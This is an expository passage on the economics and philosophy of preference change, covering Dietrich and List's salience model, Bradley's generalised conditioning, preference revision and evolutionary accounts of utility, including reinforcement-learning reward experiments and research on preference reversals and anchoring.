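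Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, criticise a more general version of the strategy. One describes outcomes finely enough for preferences among them to stay fixed, and then treats every apparent change of preference as new information about which outcome an option will lead to, as with the lottery tickets. The person must have given some probability to every outcome in advance, so she can never discover one she hadn't thought of. Going back and forth between two preferences as her surroundings change is also hard to explain, because learning rules out possibilities for good, and she would need a vast supply of distinct outcomes to keep learning about. A man fighting a drinking problem may keep out of a bar because he expects to want wine once he is inside, but a person whose preferences were fixed would have no reason to restrict her own choices in this way. Finally,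 the person must have beliefs and preferences about all the finely described outcomes, which is a lot to ask of a human mind.

These are good objections to explanations by information. They have less force against Stigler and Becker's own examples, most of which rely on costs and skills, since costs can go back down and skills can fade. A defender of fixed preferences can also reply that the man stays out of the bar because refusing wine is unpleasant when it is within reach. But this reply keeps his preferences fixed by dividing the outcome "no wine" in two, as Maurice did with his evenings at home, and a defender could do the same for any pattern of behaviour.

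An economist who is determined to explain changes in behaviour without assuming that tastes have changed can nearly always do so, so her success is poor evidence that tastes are fixed. The strategy is still useful because it makes her look for other explanations. Anyone who attributes a new fashion to a change in tastes has probably missed the role of status. Stigler and Becker noted that older people have fewer years in which to benefit from learning new skills, which may explain why they respond less to a new way of life, even if their tastes are no more rigid.

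### Preferences built from properties

Dietrich and List allow preferences to change without any new information. In their model, a person prefers things for their properties, and at any time only some of those properties affect her preferences. Someone buying a car may consider its price and safety, while her neighbour considers whether it will impress people. A man who has had gallstones may start choosing food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it is rich.

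The model starts with a set of alternatives, for example four cakes, and a set of properties that each alternative either has or lacks. The properties that currently affect the person are motivationally salient, and the set of them, M, is her motivational state. She also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. To find out whether she prefers x to y, we list the salient properties that each of them has and see which list the weighing relation puts higher. Writing ≽ for "at least as good as" and ≥ for the weighing relation,

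x ≽ y in state M if and only if {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}.

The cakes may be sweet or not, and healthy or not. Suppose the person's weighing relation is

{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > { },

where { } is the empty combination. This one ranking of combinations gives her four different rankings of the cakes, depending on what is salient.

| Salient properties | Ranking of the cakes |
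|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | sweet and healthy > healthy only > sweet only > neither |
| Sweetness | sweet and healthy = sweet only > healthy only = neither |
| Health | sweet and healthy = healthy only > sweet only = neither |
| None | all four equal |

When both properties are salient, she prefers the cake that is only healthy to the cake that is only sweet. If she stops thinking about health, the healthy cake has no salient property left, but the sweet cake still has its sweetness, so her preference reverses. She has learned nothing about either cake, and the weighing relation has not changed.

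Dietrich and List show that preferences have this structure if they satisfy two axioms. The first is that a person is indifferent between two alternatives that have the same salient properties. The second is that her preference between two alternatives stays the same when further properties become salient, if neither alternative has any of them. For example, if she starts to care whether cakes contain nuts, she should not change how she ranks two cakes without nuts.

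A stronger version of the second axiom would also cover new properties that both alternatives have. Dietrich and List don't require it, because properties can interact. For example, an applicant might rank two courses by cost until she notices that both are abroad, and then prefer the one where she has a friend.

Their theorem needs one more condition. If two motivational states are possible for a person, the state in which only their shared properties are salient must be possible too. Given this, her preferences satisfy both axioms if and only if a single weighing relation yields all of them. An example based on their proof shows why the condition matters. An applicant is comparing three courses:

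| | Near home | Cheap | Prestigious |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | yes | yes | no |
| Law | yes | no | yes |
| Medicine | no | no | no |

When she is thinking about distance and cost, she prefers law to medicine. She notices only that law is near home and notices nothing about medicine, so for her {near} > { }. When she is thinking about distance and prestige, she prefers medicine to history. She notices only that history is near home and still notices nothing about medicine, so { } > {near}. No single weighing relation allows both rankings. The axioms would rule out this pattern if she could also think about distance alone. Law and medicine are both expensive, and history and medicine both lack prestige, so the second axiom would require her to prefer law to medicine and medicine to history in that state too. But law and history are both near home, so by the first axiom she would be indifferent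 between them, and her preferences would not be transitive. If she can never think about distance alone, the axioms do not connect her two states of mind, and she can satisfy them while weighing nearness differently in each state.

The same model also applies to choices that involve other people. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both refuse. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Suppose each player's weighing relation favours the larger sum of salient payoffs. If only her own payoff is salient to a player, she prefers to refuse whatever the other does, since 3 is more than 2 and 1 is more than 0. If both players' payoffs are salient to her, she prefers to cooperate whatever the other does, since the total is then 4 instead of 3, or 3 instead of 2. She can therefore come to prefer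 cooperating without any change in her weighing relation.

### Whether the model could be wrong

The bare model is impossible to refute because it can explain any change of preference by a change in what is salient. A modeller could invent a new property for every cake in every situation, such as "the sweet cake as it looks on a Monday", let only Monday's properties be salient on Mondays, and rank those properties to match whatever the person chose that day.

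Dietrich and List reply that one additional hypothesis is enough to make the model testable. For example, if at most three properties can be salient at once, there are at most 2³ = 8 combinations of them that an alternative could have, so a person who ranked alternatives in nine levels would refute the hypothesis. Another hypothesis is that every situation makes the same properties salient, in which case a person's preferences should not vary between situations, as in the standard theory. For a full prediction, we need to say which motivational states are possible, which observable situations produce which states, and what the weighing relation is.

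Suppose we put up a health poster in the cake shop and predict that the customer will now choose the healthy, unsweet cake over the sweet, unhealthy one. If she doesn't, we may give up the model, or decide that the poster failed to make health salient or that we had her weighing relation wrong. Dietrich and List point out that scientists in other fields face the same choice when a prediction fails. That is a fair answer as long as we can find out whether health was salient without looking at which cake she chose. Otherwise we can always explain the failure away by changing the extra hypotheses.

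Dietrich and List treat salience as a primitive notion in their model and leave it to psychology to discover what produces it. It might be attention, emotion, a vivid understanding of what something is like, or just awareness of a property. They also leave open which properties can be salient together. In a study of blood donation, Richard Titmuss suggested that paying donors makes them lose sight of the good they are doing. In the model, this would mean that the salience of money can drive out the salience of helping others.

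The model also does not explain where the weighing relation comes from. With the relation in the cake example, a person can stop caring about sweetness but cannot come to dislike it, because no motivational state puts { } above {sweet}. If she comes to dislike it, her weighing relation must have changed, and the model does not explain how.

The model therefore probably does not describe fundamental changes of preference. Dietrich and List suggest that the weighing relation could be treated as a preference among things as the person perceives them. Her preferences among actual cakes would then follow from that relation and what she notices. Her deepest preferences would be as stable as Stigler and Becker's, and changes in perception would explain changes in her preferences among cakes, much as changes in costs explain changes in behaviour in their theory. Dietrich and List think that psychology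 may have to decide between the two descriptions.

Under either description, the model partly explains why a particular preference arose. It also lets us criticise preferences in a way that utilities alone do not. We can compare the properties that affect a person with the ones that ought to, and her way of weighing them with a better way. The applicant whose parents never let her imagine anything but university may prefer a place there only because it would please them. Someone who thinks this is the wrong reason can use the model to explain the objection, but the standard of what ought to matter has to come from elsewhere.

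### How one change affects the rest

Suppose the applicant works in a laboratory for a summer and loses her taste for that kind of work. We may not know why, but her other preferences should change too, because she had been hoping that university would lead to a laboratory job. Richard Bradley's generalised conditioning is a rule for working out how. In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) treats a change of preference as a matter of making up one's mind, not as the automatic product of fixed desires and new information.

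Bradley works with Jeffrey's version of decision theory. The change begins in a set of propositions A₁, A₂ and so on, of which exactly one is true. Here A₁ is "she ends up working in a laboratory" and A₂ is "she doesn't". Let p and v be her probabilities and desirabilities before the summer, and p\* and v\* those after it. For any other proposition X, the two equations, as Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, presents them, are

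p\*(X) = Σ p(X | Aᵢ) × p\*(Aᵢ)

v\*(X) = Σ [v(X and Aᵢ) + v\*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × p\*(Aᵢ | X).

The first is Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. Suppose she gives living in a city a probability of 0.8 if she works in a laboratory and 0.2 if she doesn't. If the summer lowers her probability of a laboratory job from 0.3 to 0.1, her probability of living in a city falls from 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38 to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

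The second equation does the same for desires. X can come true along with a laboratory job or without one. The term in square brackets takes the old desirability of each combination and adds the change in the desirability of Aᵢ itself. The equation then averages the results, weighting them by her new probabilities.

If the summer changes her tastes and leaves her beliefs alone, the equation reduces to

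v\*(X) = v(X) + Σ [v\*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × p(Aᵢ | X).

Suppose laboratory work has become 20 less desirable to her and other work is as desirable as before. She thinks her probability of working in a laboratory is 0.5 if she gets a place and 0.1 if she doesn't. The desirability of a place then falls from 20 to 20 − 20 × 0.5 = 10, that of staying at home from 0 to −2, and that of a wasted application from −10 to −12. With a 0.4 chance of admission, applying is now worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−12) = −3.2, which is less than −2, so she should stay at home.

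Both equations assume that some of her attitudes stay the same. If she preferred a laboratory in her home town to one abroad, she must still prefer it by as much as before, supposing that she has to work in a laboratory. Bradley calls this rigidity. It fails if she hated the work so much that she would now want any laboratory to be as far from home as possible. The change then affected more specific propositions, such as "a laboratory at home" and "a laboratory abroad", and her revision has to start from those.

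One can always find propositions fine enough for the rule to hold. Grüne-Yanoff reports that generalised conditioning can represent the step from any consistent set of beliefs and desires to any other. So the rule excludes no change of mind until we specify which propositions the experience affected directly. It takes that direct change as given and describes how the remaining attitudes must adjust. This suits the purposes of Bradley (2015), who says in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* that his principles require only consistency and do not tell anyone what to value.

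### Revising a ranking

Generalised conditioning requires a new desirability for each of the propositions where the change began. Often a person has less to go on than that. In Grüne-Yanoff's example, somebody prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After trying the food again, she finds that she prefers the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one. She can't simply add this to her other preferences, because they would then form a cycle. Three strict rankings would accommodate it:

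| New ranking | Old preferences given up |
|---|---|
| Bangladeshi > Chinese > Afghan | Afghan over Bangladeshi, Afghan over Chinese |
| Chinese > Afghan > Bangladeshi | Bangladeshi over Chinese, Afghan over Chinese |
| Chinese > Bangladeshi > Afghan | all three |

Bradley's equations do not determine which of these rankings she should adopt, since she has to assign new desirabilities to the restaurants before she can use the equations. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a method for choosing. It represents a person's preferences as a set of comparisons between pairs. When she adopts a new comparison, she should move to the consistent set that contains it and differs least from the old one. This excludes the last ranking in the table, which gives up three comparisons when giving up two is enough. The other two rankings are equally close to the old one. His method also lets her mark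 some comparisons as the last to be changed. If she is sure that she prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi, she should put the Chinese restaurant first and keep the other two in their old order.

Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons for changing preferences as little as possible. Working out a new set of preferences takes effort, and so does getting used to it, even more so. Old preferences can preserve the results of reasoning that a person has forgotten. She also can't carry out long-term plans if her preferences keep shifting. None of this applies if she has a good reason for a larger change. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants have similar food, whatever turned her against one may be a reason to think less of the other, and then the last ranking may be the right one.

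Grüne-Yanoff concludes that Hansson's method gives better advice than Bradley's in such cases. He also tried adding measures of closeness to Bradley's model. Counting how many desirabilities had to change excluded the same ranking as Hansson's method, but adding up the sizes of the changes made all three rankings equally close. The comparison is a little unfair to Bradley, as Grüne-Yanoff partly concedes, because it leaves out belief. Hansson's method contains no probabilities, so the applicant could not have used it to work out that a dislike of laboratories was a reason not to apply to university. It too begins after the first preference has changed, and does not explain why the Chinese restaurant now seems better than the Afghan one.

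David Strohmaier and Michael Messerli's model also covers whether a change takes place. It gives each of a person's preferences a degree of commitment, which measures how hard the preference is to dislodge. Commitment is different from strength of desire, since a fickle lover may want someone intensely but only for a week. An experience pushes the person towards a new preference with a certain intensity. Among the consistent rankings that include the new preference, she finds the one that requires her to give up existing preferences with the smallest total commitment. She adopts that ranking only if the intensity of the experience is greater than this total.

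Suppose the diner has a commitment of 3 to preferring Afghan food to Bangladeshi, 1 to preferring Bangladeshi to Chinese, and 2 to preferring Afghan to Chinese. The three new rankings in the table would violate commitments totalling 5, 3 and 6 respectively. A Chinese meal with an intensity of 4 would therefore move her to the second ranking. With an intensity of 2, she would enjoy the meal and keep her old preferences. A friend with the same preferences but stronger commitments might not be moved by either meal.

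This explains why the same experience can change one person's preferences and not another's, but not why an experience pushes someone towards a particular preference or how she came by her commitments. Using it requires a measure of intensity that doesn't depend on whether her preferences changed, because otherwise we could only call a meal intense after it had changed her preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest using how pleasant or unpleasant the experience was. Even then, intensity and commitment would have to be measurable on the same scale, and nobody has yet shown that they are.

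## Preferences shaped by natural selection

The models of preference change all take some starting point as given, such as the desire for distinction. Natural selection may have shaped some of these starting points, since people in every known culture grow used to what they have and compare themselves with others, and even young children do so.

In natural selection, the score is fitness, roughly the number of descendants a creature leaves. This differs from the creature's goal, which is whatever it pursues, such as food, warmth or status. Burnham and Phelan (2023), in *Biological welfare economics*, regard all human emotions, including what economists call utility, as products of selection for reproductive success relative to others. If they are right, it is puzzling that people want so many other things, since a creature that wanted only descendants ought to leave the most.

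### Why creatures want more than descendants

One difficulty is that offspring arrive too rarely to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, imagine a creature with two options. Option A gives it two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has the same probabilities the other way round. The creature cares only about offspring and doesn't know which option is better. It tries each once and commits itself to the one that produced more, choosing at random if they tie. It settles on A with probability 4/9 + ½ × 4/9 = 2/3, so its expected number of offspring is

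2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 14/9, or about 1.56.

A creature born with a liking for A always chooses it and has an average of 5/3 (about 1.67) offspring. If each generation faced the same choice, creatures with the liking would be about four times as numerous as those without it after twenty generations.

A creature without wants could inherit the habit of going to a certain tree, but the habit would work only while the fruit stayed there. The effect of fruit on the body hardly changes over thousands of generations, but the best place to find it may change within one. A creature that inherits a liking for fruit can use its own eyes to find some. Robson and Robalino compare selection to the owner of a firm who knows less than the manager about daily business and therefore pays for results instead of giving orders.

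### Wanting the act as well as its result

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that a creature that understood its world perfectly would do best to care only about descendants, since it would eat whenever eating helped it leave more of them. A creature that makes mistakes can do better if it also likes eating.

In their model, the creature decides whether to accept an option, such as a meal that a rival is guarding. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it eats and q if it doesn't. It doesn't know these probabilities, but it has an estimate, δ, of the difference p − q. Surviving has a utility of 1, and eating has a utility of y whether or not the creature survives. It therefore eats if y + δ is above zero. The value of y that gives it the best chance of surviving satisfies

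E(p − q | δ = −y) = 0.

So when the creature is undecided, eating and not eating should in fact be equally good on average. If this is already true without any liking for food, the best y is 0.

Suppose that when the creature's estimate is δ, the true difference averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. With no liking for eating (y = 0), the creature refuses a meal if δ is −0.1, although eating would raise its chance of survival by 0.05 on average. The best y is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which makes the creature refuse only meals with a δ below −0.2. This liking is useful even if the creature overrates most of its meals. If δ is usually 0.4, the true difference for those meals averages only 0.3, but the creature would eat them even without the liking. The liking changes its decision only when δ is between −0.2 and 0.

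The less informative the estimates are, the stronger the liking should be. If the true difference averaged 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best y would be 1, and the creature would eat almost regardless of what it believed. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't go without blinking for more than a few seconds, since we are unlikely ever to have good evidence that we should.

The argument assumes that selection cannot simply correct the creature's estimates. In the model, the creature has to interpret every kind of evidence by the same rule. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that this is unrealistic, but think that any creature's understanding must be crude compared with the variety of situations it meets. A small mutation can make an animal like carrots a little more, but knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would be far harder to build into a brain.

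The same model offers an explanation of temptation. Suppose a hunter has good evidence about the dangers of a hunt but poor evidence about whether he can safely miss a meal, because famine may follow years of plenty. A strong liking for steak would send him on hunts that he rightly thinks too dangerous, and a weak one would let him pass up a steak in front of him. In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, the best solution gives him a utility of 1/8 for eating a steak and −1/4 for leaving one that is in plain view. He then has an extra incentive of 1/8 to hunt for a steak and 3/8 to eat one in front of him.

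A dieter with such preferences has a reason to avoid a steakhouse even if she is certain to order the salad. This also gives defenders of fixed preferences an independent reason to count refusing wine in a bar as a different outcome from having none at home.

### Utility that moves with expectations

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a creature can have feelings of any strength and can tell any two expected utilities apart. Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, drop both assumptions. In their model, happiness ranges from 0 to 1, and a person cannot rank two acts if the difference in expected happiness is too small.

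Suppose a forager must choose between a grove that yields an average of 52 pieces of fruit a day and one that yields 48. Both yields are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. She can't notice a difference in expected happiness of less than 0.05. If her happiness rose evenly from 0 with no fruit to 1 with a hundred pieces, the groves would differ by only 0.04, and she would have to choose at random. But if her happiness were 0 below 50 pieces and 1 above, the better grove would make her happy on 58 per cent of days and the other on 42 per cent, and she could tell them apart.

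Rayo and Becker prove that an all-or-nothing function of this kind is the best one possible. As the smallest noticeable difference shrinks, the best place for the step approaches the expected yield of the person's best choice. The step has to move when that yield changes. If a good season raises the averages to 82 and 78 and the step stays at 50, either grove will make the forager happy more than 99 per cent of the time, and she will again be unable to choose. With the step at 80, she can choose as well as before. She has much more fruit but is no happier on average than before.

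When last year's yield is the best forecast of this year's, it becomes the standard she judges by, and she gets used to whatever she has. If she and her neighbours share the same weather, their yields help to distinguish a good choice from a good season. The best standard is then

her yield last year + (neighbours' average this year − neighbours' average last year).

If her yield rises from 50 to 60 while theirs rises from 50 to 65, the standard is 65 and she is unhappy. The all-or-nothing response depends on the assumption that extreme feelings within the limits have no harmful effects. If they used up energy or damaged her health, the best function could be a smooth S-shaped curve.

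Robson and Robalino describe a related model, in which a creature sorts outcomes into bands and can't rank two outcomes in the same band. Its utility from an outcome is the number of dividing lines below that outcome. To make as few mistakes as possible with nine lines, it should place them so that a tenth of the outcomes it meets fall in each band. It then chooses wrongly 5 per cent of the time, and its utility rises most steeply where outcomes are most common.

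Minimising the number of mistakes treats them all equally, although confusing 5 pieces of fruit with 40 does more harm than confusing 50 with 51. Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, takes the harm into account and finds that utility should rise steeply where choices are frequent and mistakes greatly reduce fitness. The creature should move some lines to where outcomes are rare, because the bands there are wide and mistakes can be large. If fitness is proportional to the amount of fruit, and amounts in one range are eight times as common as in another, utility should be four times as steep in the common range, rather than the eight times that would minimise the number of mistakes.

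A creature can place the lines roughly correctly without knowing how common each outcome is. In the version that only minimises mistakes, whenever an outcome falls between two lines, they move a small step towards each other. Robson and Robalino report a simulation in which outcomes improve permanently after 20,000 periods. Average utility jumps, then falls back to its old level as the lines adjust to the better outcomes.

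They connect this with a 1998 study by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, who found that students in Michigan and Los Angeles were about equally satisfied with their lives, though the Michigan students expected people in Los Angeles to be more satisfied. Psychologists distinguish the utility that guides a decision, such as whether to move, from the utility a person experiences afterwards. Robson and Samuelson (2011) discuss how selection might have separated the two. As Robson and Robalino describe this account, moving to Los Angeles need not be a mistake, because the first kind of utility is the best guide to whether to go and the second is the best guide to choices after arriving. This defends the move by the standard of fitness, but someone who moved to be happier would still be disappointed.

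### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested the difference between goal and score with reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The experimenters chose a measure of fitness and searched for the reward function whose agents achieved the most of it. They defined the best reward function as

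r\* = the r that maximises E[F(h)],

where h is the life history of an agent that learns with reward function r, F(h) is its fitness, and the average is over the environments the agent might live in.

In one experiment, the agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with gapped walls dividing the grid into four rooms. One corner of the grid held food and another held water, and their positions varied from one environment to the next. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for one step and added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to its fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

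Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. They tested each function on a sample of environments and averaged the fitness of the agents. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Agents with this reward function achieved more fitness than agents with any function that rewarded only the absence of hunger, the designers' own measure of success. Every function that outperformed the best of these hunger-only functions penalised hungry agents for also being thirsty. The best penalty was 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties worked. If avoiding thirst brought too much reward, agents kept drinking and didn't eat often enough.

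In another experiment, the food was in two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave hungry agents a slightly better reward when a box was half open, −0.01 instead of −0.05. These agents learned to open boxes while there was nothing to eat, so they could get the food as soon as it appeared. Agents with the fitness-based reward function, which rewarded only eating, had to start learning when the food appeared. Singh, Lewis and colleagues also report in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that agents with the best reward function ran back and forth between the boxes, while those with the fitness-based one mostly waited by a single box for it to close.

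The best reward function can never do worse than the designers' measure, because that measure is among the candidates. It does better only because the agents have limits. An agent that already knew the rules of the grid and could plan its whole life would need no penalty for thirst, since it would work out that it had to drink to eat. These agents start without that knowledge, and they discount later rewards by 1 per cent a step, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for little more than a third of its value. With a penalty for thirst, they get immediate feedback that something is wrong.

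The agents are also limited in how they explore. They start by valuing every action at about zero. If being hungry brings a small negative reward, the actions they have tried soon look worse than those they haven't, so they try new ones. Agents with a reward of zero for being hungry lacked this incentive, and Singh and colleagues think this is why they did so badly. The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the environment, and a better learner might need a different one. Similarly, Samuelson and Swinkels's creature needs to like food only because its estimates are wrong.

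These experiments show that a reward different from fitness can raise fitness, but the experimenters chose the features that the reward could depend on and set the rate at which boxes closed so that visiting both would be worthwhile. They also tried every candidate reward function, which selection cannot do. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* describes a simulation in which rewards evolve through birth and death.

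The 2024 paper reports that rewards stopped evolving when food was too plentiful, and that scarcer food led to smaller rewards for movement. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food.

### Preferences that other players can see

A creature's preferences can affect its fitness through how others treat it, as well as through its own actions. Suppose two players have 10 units of fitness to divide. One proposes a split in whole units, and the other accepts it or refuses, in which case neither gets anything. The proposer wants as many units as possible. If he knows that the responder also wants only units, he offers 1, and she accepts because 1 is better than nothing. If he knows that she hates unfair offers and would refuse anything below 4, he offers 4. She gets the larger offer because she is willing to give up units to refuse a smaller one, though she never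 has to do so.

The advantage disappears if the proposer can't tell which type of responder he faces. Suppose a fraction q of responders would refuse anything below 4. The proposer keeps 6 if he offers 4, and an average of 9 × (1 − q) if he offers 1. If q is below one third, he offers 1, so responders who want only units get 1 and the others get nothing. If q is above one third, he offers everyone 4 and both types score the same. Selection still works slightly against those who refuse low offers, because when a proposer offers 1 by mistake, they get nothing and the others get 1.

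Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this way of modelling selection, called the indirect evolutionary approach, in 1992 to explain why people reciprocate. In this approach, preferences determine behaviour, behaviour determines fitness, and fitness determines which preferences spread. In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya applied it to games between two players from the same population and allowed the players to have any preferences over the outcomes.

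Researchers have found that when players can see each other's preferences, an outcome can last only if it is efficient, meaning that no other strategy shared by everyone would give higher average fitness. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, where both players get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both refuse. In a population where everyone refuses, newcomers might refuse when they meet the old type but cooperate with each other. They would spread because they would score 1 against the old type and 2 among themselves.

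When preferences are hidden, newcomers can't recognise each other. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that a lasting outcome must then be a Nash equilibrium in fitness, meaning that no player could gain fitness by acting differently while the others carried on as before. Players may want things other than fitness, as long as they act as fitness maximisers would. The results for non-random choices mostly hold if players see each other's preferences nearly always or hardly ever. But even a small chance of seeing them can undermine an inefficient outcome that would last if preferences were completely hidden.

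This argument depends on how well people can read each other. If responders who wanted only units could easily imitate the signs of someone who hates unfair offers, proposers would learn to ignore those signs. The argument also explains why responders refuse low offers but not why they settle for 4, since a responder known to refuse anything below 9 would get 9.

Unselfish preferences can also spread when other players can't observe them, if players tend to meet their own type. Suppose that a player in the prisoner's dilemma meets her own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A cooperator gets 2 against another cooperator and 0 against someone who doesn't cooperate, so cooperators average about 2r while they are rare. The others average about 1. Cooperators therefore spread if r is above one half.

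### Predictions and explanations after the fact

We can easily invent an evolutionary explanation for a preference we already know about. If the applicant wants a place at university, we can say that selection gave her a desire for status, and if she would rather stay at home, that it gave her a desire to be near her family. Her ancestors never applied to universities, so any explanation must connect her preference to something older, and there are many candidates.

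The models have the same weakness to some extent. Rayo and Becker began with evidence that people get used to what they have and compare themselves with others, so their model gains little support from implying both, and more from implications they did not start with. In their formula, higher past yields for the neighbours lower the standard by which the forager judges his own yield. A neighbour who has always been richer should therefore bother someone less than one who has recently overtaken him, which the usual models of envy and habit don't imply.

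Samuelson and Swinkels explain why natural selection would make people fear snakes. Suppose a walk through a swamp with poisonous snakes carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and otherwise seems harmless, while a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 of those who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous, but most people who eat it survive and learn to avoid it. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe may keep crossing it until a snake kills him. Selection should therefore produce the strongest fears of dangers that give no warning, and researchers could test this prediction on dangers other than snakes.

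Researchers can also test the assumptions directly. Robson and Robalino describe an experiment by William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz (2014), who measured two monkeys' utilities for fruit juice from their choices between gambles and guaranteed amounts, much as the standard gamble does. When the monkeys received juice unexpectedly, the activity of their dopamine neurons increased with the amount of juice in a similar way to their measured utilities. This supports the idea that utility is a physical quantity in the brain, which would make it subject to limits and noise. But the experiment used only two monkeys, and neuroscientists disagree about whether dopamine reflects learning or desire.

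The most surprising prediction is that selection should favour people who are more averse to risks they share with others than to the same risks faced independently. Suppose each member of a population has an even chance of one offspring or three. If their luck is independent, a large population doubles every generation and grows about a million-fold in twenty. If they all have the same luck, a typical run of ten good and ten bad generations multiplies it by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Each individual faces the same chances in both cases, so people who cared only about their own outcomes would be indifferent between the two risks. Robson and Robalino report that experiments by Ryan Oprea and Robalino (2024) found greater aversion to shared risk, even when people shared it only with others in the laboratory.

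This is better evidence than a story about status, because the theory came before the experiments. But the prediction depends on the details of the model. Robson and Robalino note that the difference disappears if births and deaths happen continuously at rates that don't depend on age. It generally returns if the rates vary with age, although independent risk is not always the better one. Rayo and Becker's model suggests that a shared loss should hurt less, because it leaves people's standing relative to their neighbours unchanged, so an evolutionary explanation would also have been available if the experiments had found that people preferred shared risks.

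## Preferences shaped by experience, questions and institutions

Natural selection may explain why people want food and status, but not why the applicant is indifferent between staying at home and exactly a one-in-three chance of a place. Researchers who use the standard gamble assume that she had this preference before anybody asked about it. Psychologists have found that people often form a preference while answering a question, and that a different question would have led them to a different preference. They call such preferences constructed. Economists have a broader term, endogenous, for any preference produced or altered by the situation, institution or choice they are studying.

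### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet had a 0.99 chance of winning $4 and a 0.01 chance of losing $1, for expected winnings of $3.95. The long shot had a 0.33 chance of winning $16 and a 0.67 chance of losing $2, for expected winnings of $3.94. About an hour later, the students imagined that they owned each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

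Participants chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83 per cent of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet, then prices it at $4 and the long shot at $6. The long shot is as good to her as $6, and the safer bet is as good to her as $4. She prefers $6 to $4, yet she also prefers the safer bet to the long shot. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function fits them.

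Carelessness alone should produce about as many reversals in one direction as in the other. For each bet, the table shows how often students who chose it later contradicted that choice with their prices.

| Participants | Prices | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | selling, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | buying, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
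| 14 | selling, real money | 56% | 11% |

In the last experiment, the students played the bets on a roulette wheel, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave their final ones.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. The results of their second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, support this explanation. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safer bet's, the more often people priced the long shot higher, but this difference did not affect which bet they chose. The possible losses affected their choices but not their prices.

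In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott reported experiments intended "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", but preference reversals persisted. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found them among customers of a Las Vegas casino.

Later work has made the cycle look less serious. To encourage honest selling prices, experimenters usually draw a random offer and buy the bet if the offer is at least the stated price. Somebody who obeys the independence axiom does best by naming their true price, but somebody with Allais's preferences may not. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman used a design that avoids this problem, and attributed only about a tenth of reversals to intransitive preferences and most of the rest to overpricing of the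 long shot. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) tested the effects of incentives, repetition, feedback and markets, and succeeded in making reversals less common, according to Collins and James (2015). People may therefore learn to price bets consistently, but we can't tell from this whether they have discovered what they wanted all along or have formed a preference in the process.

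### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 American business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product at an arbitrary price, the last two digits of their social security number in dollars. Then they wrote down the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. The 20 per cent of students with the highest digits offered an average of $55.64 for the keyboard, while the 20 per cent with the lowest offered $16.09. But more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

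Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. She is asked whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary wine, a price taken from the last two digits of her Social Security number. She has no settled answer, but says yes. To be consistent, she must then value both wines at $25 or more, and the rare one above the ordinary one. Her later answers will be orderly because she remembers the first and keeps to it. An economist could fit a utility function to her answers, although its level depends on a chance number.

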